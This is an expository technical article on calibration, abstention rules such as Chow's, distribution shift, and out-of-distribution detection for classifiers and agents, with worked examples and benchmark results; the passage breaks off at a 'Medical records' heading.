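# Calibration, abstention and out-of-distribution detection in learned agents

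## What calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection are

Calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection would let a machine-learned system take account of the limits of its competence. A calibrated system attaches a probability to each answer, and those probabilities match how often the answers are right. A selective predictor answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the system's training data. Selective prediction goes back to the 1950s, when engineers wanted machines that read printed characters to reject a smudged letter rather than guess. Interest in all three has grown because developers now deploy learned systems in settings that no training set fully covers. A system that recognised an unfamiliar setting could stop or ask a person, and so avoid harm even where it lacked skill. Researchers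 have not settled whether training can reliably produce such a system.

### What the training objective leaves open

Training searches a large family of policies (rules that map situations to actions) for one with the best average score over the training distribution. Suppose a warehouse cart must obey a signal lamp. In training the lamp is green 70% of the time and red 30% of the time. Driving on green and stopping on red each earn 1 point, calling an operator earns half a point, and anything else earns nothing. In the warehouse where the cart will work there is also an amber lamp, which means that a person is on the track. The average score J of a policy π, with r for the points earned, is

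J(π) = 0.7 · r(green, π(green)) + 0.3 · r(red, π(red)) + 0 · r(amber, π(amber))

A policy that drives on amber and a policy that stops on amber both score 1. They would still tie if the penalty for driving on amber were a million points, because the penalty is multiplied by amber's probability in training, which is zero. More training data from the same distribution would not change this. What the trained cart does on amber therefore depends on things outside the objective, such as the structure of the network, its starting weights, or how similar amber looks to green.

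On every lamp in training, calling the operator earns less than the right action, so a cart that has learned well never calls. This habit may not carry over to amber, but nothing in the objective counteracts it.

Adding a small proportion of amber lamps to the training distribution doesn't help much. If amber appears once in a million situations and driving through it loses 1,000 points, the mistake lowers the average score by only 0.001 points. A training set of 100,000 situations also has about a 90% chance of containing no amber lamps.

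Definitions in learning theory have the same limit. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) gives the standard definition of true error, which is the probability that a classifier f disagrees with the correct labelling f* on an input X drawn from a distribution D.

er_D(f) = P( f(X) ≠ f*(X) ), with X drawn from D

A classifier's error rate is defined relative to a distribution D from which inputs are drawn. A proof that the error rate is below 1% therefore covers only inputs drawn from D, and it usually assumes that the training examples were drawn independently from D too. The proof can hold even if the classifier is wrong on every input in a set to which D assigns zero probability.

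### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n_m:

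ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · | accuracy(m) − confidence(m) |, summed over the bins m = 1, …, M

For example, a system might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the 60 right, which is 75%, and 24 of the 40, which is 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

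ECE is easy to compute but can be misleading. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. The choice of bins can also change which of two methods scores better, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of confidence estimation for agents built on large language models. More fundamentally, a perfectly calibrated system can still be useless. If the system above gave all 100 of its predictions a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would be zero, since 69 of them are right, but nobody could use those scores to tell good answers from bad.

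Proper scoring rules avoid the bins. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong, lower scores being better), has this property. If the true chance of being right is q and the report is c, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

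which is smallest at c = q. Replace the square with the plain absolute difference and the property disappears: the expected score becomes q + c(1 − 2q), so anyone who is more likely right than wrong does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score on the 100 predictions is 0.222. Lowering the confidence of the first 60 from 0.9 to 0.75, their actual accuracy, improves it to about 0.209. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.69 yields 0.214, which is better than the original overconfident system but worse than the corrected one. The score thus improves both with calibration and with separating easy cases from hard ones, though the gain from separation is small here because the two groups differ by only 15 percentage points in accuracy.

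### When to decline to answer

A selective predictor has one rule for answering and another for deciding whether to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. If the system in the example answers everything, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 31%. If it answers only the 60 confident cases, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate falls to 25%. Varying the confidence threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve. A good selective predictor's error rate falls steeply as coverage decreases.

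The curve does not settle where on it to stand. That takes a judgement about what an unanswered input costs, and Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, put the problem in those terms while working on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation. He returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. Let e(x) be the probability that the system's answer to input x is wrong, and let a(x) be 1 if it abstains on x and 0 if it answers. The expected cost is the average over inputs of

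(1 − a(x)) · e(x) + a(x) · c

The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so minimising the loss on each input minimises the average. Answering x contributes e(x) and abstaining contributes c. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is therefore to abstain when e(x) is greater than c and answer when it is less; when they are equal, either choice is optimal. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the rule for any fixed model and any measure of loss, with the expected loss at x in place of e(x).

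With two possible labels and c = 0.2, the rule is to answer only when one label has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. Errors in the probability near the threshold can change the decision and increase the loss. In the example of 100 predictions, the confident group is wrong 25% of the time, so with c = 0.2 the system should decline everything, for a loss of 100 × 0.2 = 20. A system that trusts its own probability of 0.9 computes an error probability of 0.1 and answers all 60 cases in that group. Its loss is 15 from the errors and 8 from the 40 abstentions, or 23 in total.

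The loss from abstaining is often unknown. A designer can instead fix a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both versions have the same kind of solution as Chow's: the predictor gives its best available answer when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and, where needed, chooses between the two at random, with a suitable probability, when it is exactly at the threshold. A score that ranks inputs from safest to riskiest is therefore enough for selective prediction once someone has tuned the threshold on data, even if the score is not a probability.

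Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) instead asked what a learner can guarantee from m labelled examples when one of its hypotheses is exactly right. They showed that a learner with finitely many hypotheses can avoid all errors by answering only where all the hypotheses that fit the examples agree. With high probability, the share of inputs it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, avoiding all errors can force the learner to decline every input.

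### Distribution shift and the two kinds of uncertainty

All of these quantities are averages over a distribution of inputs and correct answers. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use, and it matters which part of the distribution has changed. Several kinds of shift can affect a program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays.

- Under covariate shift the inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not, as when the hospital starts to see many more elderly patients whose X-rays call for the same diagnoses as before.
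- Under label shift the answers change in frequency. An epidemic makes pneumonia five times as common, although an X-ray of pneumonia looks as it always did.
- Under concept shift the same input calls for a different answer, for instance because doctors have revised the criteria for the diagnosis.
- The program can also meet a disease that was absent from training, in which case none of its available labels is correct.

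An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. It is most likely to work on new diseases and large covariate shifts. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs have not changed. Calibration alone does not protect against these shifts, because a system calibrated on one distribution may be miscalibrated on another, as often happens in tests on shifted data.

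Shift also makes the source of uncertainty important. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, so more data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked. The right probability of heads is one half for both coins. A single toss of the second coin would reveal how all its later tosses will land, but tossing the fair coin wouldn't help predict its next toss.

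Information theory gives the distinction a formula, which Lin and colleagues set out for a learner that holds a probability distribution over many candidate models θ. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and I for mutual information, the amount that learning one quantity would reveal about another,

H(averaged prediction) = average over θ of H(prediction of θ) + I(outcome; θ)

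The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the candidate models' predictions differ. For the fair coin, every candidate assigns heads a probability of one half, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For the trick coin, each candidate assigns all the probability to one side, but the candidates differ on which side, so the whole bit is epistemic.

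A trained neural network is usually a single model rather than a distribution over models, so the formula gives it an epistemic term of zero no matter how little it has learned about the input. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as training several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

### Why one ability does not bring the others

Suppose that 95% of a classifier's inputs are familiar and 5% are not, and that it assigns confidence 0.9 to all of them. It is right on 92% of the familiar inputs and 52% of the unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 90%. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show that it is much less accurate on the unfamiliar inputs. Calibration compares confidence with average accuracy, so it can miss overconfidence on a small group of novel inputs.

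Novelty detection can also flag inputs that the model handles well. For example, a classifier of animal photographs may still classify pictures accurately when they come from a new camera that adds a slight blue tint. A sensitive detector will correctly flag all of these pictures as different from the training data, but abstaining on them reduces coverage and prevents hardly any errors.

Selective prediction differs from both calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Halving every confidence that a calibrated system reports ruins its calibration but doesn't change the ranking of its answers, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. And many of the inputs that a selective predictor should decline are not novel. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may resemble hundreds of training examples, half labeled 1 and half labeled 7.

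### What changes when the predictor acts

An agent's actions affect which inputs come next, unlike a classifier's answers in the simplest setting, so a mistake can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. Its mistakes also vary greatly in severity, and some are permanent. If an error incurs a loss of L instead of 1, and abstaining incurs a loss of c, the derivation of Chow's rule still holds and the agent should abstain when the probability of error exceeds c/L. With c = 0.1, a draft email that the user can correct (L = 1) is worth attempting at a 5% risk of error, but deleting a customer database (L = 100) is worth attempting only if the risk is below one in a thousand. To apply the rule to the deletion, the agent needs an error probability that is accurate at one in a thousand, for a kind of decision on which it may have very little data. A good ECE on ordinary cases does not guarantee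 that accuracy.

Chow's c is a fixed penalty for abstaining, which is reasonable for a machine that passes a smudged letter to a clerk. For an agent, abstaining is another action with its own consequences. A car that stops in the fast lane because the road looks strange is still in danger, and a file transfer that halts halfway may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. Lin and colleagues observe that risk-coverage curves leave out the consequences of partial work and irreversibility. They think the decision should depend on the gain in expected utility from intervening now instead of carrying on. This gain can be very different in two situations with the same probability of failure if only one of the failures is recoverable.

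An agent can be calibrated on each step of a task and still be miscalibrated on the whole task. Lin and colleagues give a two-step case in which each step succeeds with probability one half and the agent assigns one half to each, so it is perfectly calibrated on each step. Multiplying the two gives one quarter for the whole task. But if both steps succeed when the same hidden coin lands heads, the true probability is one half. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, it is zero.

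An agent has an advantage over a classifier because it can often act to reduce its uncertainty before committing to a decision. It can repeat a query to an unreliable tool, look up a missing fact, or ask the user which of two readings of an instruction was meant. The best action depends on the source of the uncertainty, since looking up facts won't resolve an ambiguity that exists only in the user's request.

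## Testing confidence estimates on shifted data

An agent can use its confidence to decide when to stop only if that confidence falls when its accuracy does. This is convenient to test with image classifiers, because a researcher can blur or darken a photograph by a known amount without changing its correct label. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on images and similar tests on text and advertising data. They found that confidence estimates got worse as the data differed more from the training set, even when a standard correction had made the estimates accurate on ordinary test data.

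### Overconfidence on familiar data

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older design.

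Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower this loss further by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one run, the network's probabilities for test images became less accurate, which raised the loss, while its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

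Temperature scaling corrects much of this with a single number. A classifier computes a score z_k for each label k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T makes them more even, and a smaller T makes them more extreme. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held out from training. Changing T doesn't change how the labels rank, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1).

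In this way Guo and colleagues cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also cut the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They assumed that the training, held-out and test examples all came from the same distribution.

### How the benchmark produced shift

Ovadia and colleagues trained and tuned each classifier in the usual way, then tested it on data that differed from the training set by increasing amounts.

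The researchers rotated images of handwritten digits or slid them sideways. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. The advertising data had 37 million examples from a public contest to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. They replaced categorical features in this data with random values and raised the probability of replacement step by step. For text, they trained a classifier on messages from ten internet newsgroups and tested it on messages from ten others. None of the classifier's labels is correct for those messages, so they tested whether its predictions became less certain.

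They compared several ways of obtaining a confidence estimate:

- The plain network's confidence is the largest of its output probabilities.
- Temperature scaling adjusts those probabilities with a T chosen on unshifted data.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switches off a different random set of units each time, and averages the predictions.
- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data.
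- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from those distributions.

Versions of dropout and SVI that treat only the network's last layer as uncertain take less computation, but on the distorted photographs they did little or no better than the plain network.

### What happened as the shift grew

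Accuracy fell under every method as the shift increased, and calibration also got worse. The table gives the ECE over all the shifted versions of three data sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
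| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |

Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on the photographs, but by a smaller proportion where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it cut the plain network's median ECE by about 60% and the upper-quartile ECE by less than 40%. On ImageNet it cut them by 29% and 21%. On the advertising data it made calibration worse.

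Even the improvement on ImageNet was smaller than it appears from the ECE. The median Brier score, which measures more than calibration, fell only from 0.733 to 0.726. The ensemble lowered it to 0.667.

Performance on unshifted data did not reliably predict performance under shift. On the photographs, the methods had similarly low ECE when the distortion was slight, and their ECE diverged only as the distortion grew. On handwritten digits, SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but had by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. SVI did not keep this advantage on harder problems. It did very badly on the advertising data, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

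Deep ensembles did best overall, perhaps partly because separately trained networks tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and can differ elsewhere. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "dog" 0.95, their average is close to one half for each. Extra size does not seem to explain the result, since doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they took five times as much computation to train and run as one.

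The method doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree on an unfamiliar input. If they have all learned the same misleading cue, their average is as overconfident as each network alone. On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was no better than the plain network's. On a genomics task, the test mixed DNA from the ten classes of bacteria in the training set with DNA from 60 other classes. Among predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

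### Why a correction for one distribution fails on another

A recalibration method estimates how often the classifier is right at each score. Write s for the score and P for the distribution of the held-out examples. The ideal correction is then

g_P(s) = probability that the answer is right, given score s, for inputs drawn from P

The ideal correction for inputs from another distribution Q is g_Q. We can estimate it from examples from P only if scores and accuracy are related in the same way under both distributions.

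The relation between a classifier's score and its accuracy can change even under covariate shift. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 both to easy pictures, which it gets right 90% of the time, and to hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. If three quarters of the pictures with this score are easy, the classifier is right on 80% of them and the score is calibrated. If the camera moves to a place where three quarters of them are hard, accuracy at that score falls to 60%, so no function of the score alone can give the correct accuracy in both places.

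Temperature scaling is more limited still, because it fits only one number. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives every clear picture a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 75% of them. As above, T = 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and reduces the ECE from 0.15 to zero. If fog lowers the raw confidence to 0.8 and the accuracy to 55%, the same T turns 0.8 (4 to 1) into 0.67 (2 to 1), which leaves an ECE of 0.12. This is better than the uncorrected 0.25, but the classifier is far from calibrated. Lowering the confidence to 0.55 would take a T of about 7, and finding that value would require labelled pictures taken in fog.

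### Newer architectures

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were fairly small and mostly older designs. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers and found that some newer families did much better. The best were MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which adapts an architecture first developed for language. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets depend on. Both still lost accuracy and calibration on distorted ImageNet pictures, but their calibration worsened more slowly, with or without temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

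Minderer and colleagues compared types of network and found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures of the same objects, and on photographs chosen to fool a ResNet. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration under shift, but they compared methods of estimating confidence while keeping the type of network roughly constant. So a test on familiar data can help in choosing an architecture, even though correcting the confidence on that data may achieve little under shift.

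They could not fully explain the differences between families. For one ResNet-based model, increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE on ordinary images at 0.0185 after temperature scaling, so they suspected that the architecture was responsible. Small differences in ECE also call for caution, because the estimate has a bias that depends on the model's accuracy, and because changing the number of bins reversed the relation between ECE and error rate among their ResNet variants.

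Minderer and colleagues also asked whether calibration matters much compared with accuracy. They compared two ResNet-based models as selective predictors with a fixed penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's rule. One model's error rate was 0.08 lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. This more accurate model had the lower total penalty at abstention rates of up to 70%. That is some reason to prefer accuracy, but the difference in calibration was very small, and a model that is badly overconfident under shift could incur a much larger penalty.

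### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests support the findings that the choice of model makes a large difference and that corrections fitted on familiar data remain unreliable when the data shifts. They also suggest that newer models are not always better calibrated.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer. As the pictures became more distorted, the newer models' accuracy fell and, surprisingly, so did their ECE. On newly collected photographs, their ECE dropped by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

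Hekler and colleagues explain the falling ECE as two errors cancelling. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, which brought the two closer together in models that began underconfident. The falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that these classifiers respond well to unfamiliar pictures, since the same change would have made a perfectly calibrated model overconfident. Still, the change was smaller in the newer models, which is a real improvement.

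Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and the protection it gave. At the two highest levels of distortion, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 over the uncorrected model. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the classifiers on pictures of skin lesions and then distorted those pictures, calibration error rose with the error rate in every classifier, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They credit the good results on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, but they did not vary the pretraining, so they could not separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

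Distorted photographs are also an artificial kind of shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as a different X-ray scanner, a different tissue-staining method, or wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Ensembles improved calibration further, and ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results.

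For single models, adding some unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the recalibration data was the most effective step. It worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so with that method the extra images can only have changed the classifier's general level of confidence, not taught it to tell familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why Roschewitz and colleagues often found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data.

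*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on satellite images, shows that temperature scaling can do little when the temperature is fitted only on clear images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors.

Results for vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, vary widely. Models that classify a picture by matching it to written category names can do well. In *M-PFT* (2026), an untuned model of this kind had an average ECE of 3.9% over four shifted versions of ImageNet, and the paper's tuning method reduced this to 2.0%. Models that answer questions about a picture in words have done worse in some tests. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000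 questions but answered 55.6% of them correctly. Part of this gap may come from the way the experimenters computed confidence from the probabilities of very short answers.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss unreliable confidence estimates. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 kinds of distortion. Mild distortion sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities the models assigned to the options less reliable. The researchers selected 849 questions on which distortion changed the answers of three small models, so their results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

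Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on photographs of food, with 100 pictures per condition. Compression, blur, glare and tilt did little harm. In severe low light, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, fell from 99% to 22%, which is no better than guessing among four options, but its average stated confidence stayed at 0.87. The average probability of the words in its answers had separated right answers from wrong ones well under milder conditions, but in severe low light it fell by only 0.06 and hardly separated them. The sample is small, and the separation on clear pictures was measured with only one wrong answer, but the drop in accuracy in low light is too large to be chance.

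Ferdous also tried temperature scaling. The model was slightly underconfident on clear pictures, so the best T was 0.5, which squares the odds. This cut the ECE on those pictures from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same T raised a confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Where lighting may be poor, Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the picture reaches the model, since a threshold on the model's confidence would accept the wrong answers.

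## Detecting inputs unlike the training data, and the limits of detection

The image-quality check that Ferdous recommends is a simple out-of-distribution detector that tests the picture itself rather than the model's confidence. More general detectors score how closely an input resembles the training data. They work well when novel inputs look very different from familiar ones, but much less well when the difference is subtle. Researchers have also proved that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of novelty from familiar data alone.

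### How detectors score an input

In the formulas below, a higher score s(x) means the input x is more familiar, so the detector flags inputs that score below a threshold. The developer usually sets the threshold using familiar data, for example at the score that 95% of familiar inputs exceed.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is the maximum softmax probability, the same confidence that Ovadia and colleagues took from the plain network:

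s(x) = max over k of p_k

The probability p_k of each label depends only on the differences between the classifier's raw scores z_k. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives raw scores of 10 and 7 to a picture of a cat, and 3 and 0 to a picture of an airplane. Its confidence is 0.95 both times, although the network responded much more weakly to the airplane. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the overall level of the raw scores:

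s(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

With T = 1, the cat gets an energy score of 10.05 and the airplane gets 3.05.

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers e(x) that its second-to-last layer computes from the input. Lee and colleagues (2018) calculated the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, together with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. They then scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

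s(x) = − min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

A deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 contributes 25 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. Sun and colleagues (2022) instead used the distance from e(x) to its k-th closest training example, which avoids assuming that each class forms a single oval cluster.

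A developer can also train the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, the training data include a set of unrelated inputs, and the network minimises

average over familiar (x, y) of ℓ(f(x), y) + β · average over outliers x′ of ℓ(f(x′), u)

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, β is a weight and u gives every label the same probability. The network learns to spread its probabilities evenly on the outliers, and ideally it will do the same on other novel inputs.

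A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over inputs without using labels. The detector flags inputs with low density under the model.

### How well the detectors do

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two novel ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

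The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, measures a detector at a single threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that also pass. These novel inputs are false positives because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar". Some papers instead report the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake at the threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs, so figures under the two conventions are not comparable.

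Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 classifiers with ImageNet as the familiar data. Scores that use only the classifier's outputs, such as the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, had an average FPR95 of over 60%, which means they missed most of the novel pictures. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the scores, is still competitive with the best methods on newer benchmarks. Combining it with the Mahalanobis distance helped for some models and data sets but not consistently.

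The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own data set, MultiNLI, but its FPR95 on two other data sets was above 95% and 92%. Flagging inputs at random would give an FPR95 of 95%.

### Rare novelty and false alarms

Neither measure reflects how rare novel inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 novel ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged inputs, or about 1.9%, are novel.

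In general, if a share α of inputs is novel and the detector flags a share t of novel inputs and a share f of familiar ones,

share of alarms that are right = αt / (αt + (1 − α)f)

For half of the alarms in the example to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of familiar inputs while still catching 95% of novel ones. Half of the alarms would also be right if the detector stayed the same but 5% of inputs were novel. The output-based detectors on ImageNet are much weaker. When they flagged 5% of familiar pictures, they caught fewer than 40% of novel ones on average, so with one novel input in 1,000, fewer than 0.8% of their alarms would be right.

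False alarms add up for an agent that checks every step of a task. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it will stop an average of five times in 100 familiar steps. If the alarms were independent, it would finish only about 0.6% of such tasks without interruption. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the alarms would cluster in some tasks, but the average would still be five.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if a second check takes little effort. In the example, the detector flags 50,900 of a million inputs for that check, and only about one in 19,000 of the unflagged inputs is novel. An alarm alone, however, would be a poor reason for an agent to abandon its task.

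### Why generative models preferred house numbers

A generative model estimates how probable each input is, but it can assign high likelihood to inputs unlike its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers from another data set, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore have been more likely to flag the training photographs than the house numbers.

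A simple case shows how this can happen even to a perfect model. Suppose that a familiar picture has d pixel values, each independent with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of a picture x is then

log p(x) = constant − ½ · Σ_i x_i²

For a familiar picture, the sum is about d. For a flatter picture, whose pixel values have a variance of only ¼, the sum is about d/4, so its log-likelihood is higher by 3d/8. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values, so the difference is 1,152 and the density at the flat picture is higher by a factor of e to the power 1,152. Yet familiar data would almost never contain a picture so flat, because such pictures occupy so small a volume that their total probability is negligible. House-number pictures tend to be smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so this could explain a good part of the result.

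If this is the explanation, the detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. In the example, the log-likelihood of familiar pictures has a standard deviation of about 39, so a flat picture is about 29 standard deviations too high and easy to catch. Li and colleagues object that a "typical" input can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

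Zhang and colleagues (2021) attributed the failure to errors in the model. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Zhang's group considered it implausible that the relevant novel inputs really lie where familiar data have high density. They argued that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to make detection fail, even if familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. On this view, the model's density estimates for house numbers are wrong because its training data contained none. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) pointed to the architecture of normalizing flows, a family of generative models that turn random noise into a picture through a series of reversible steps.

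Li and colleagues make a more general objection. The odds that x is novel depend on a ratio of two densities:

odds of novelty = α / (1 − α) · p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

A generative model of familiar data estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose that familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks inputs from low to high and reaches 0.92, the best possible here. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with ImageNet features, where detection steadily improved as they deliberately made a density model fit the familiar data less well.

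### Medical records

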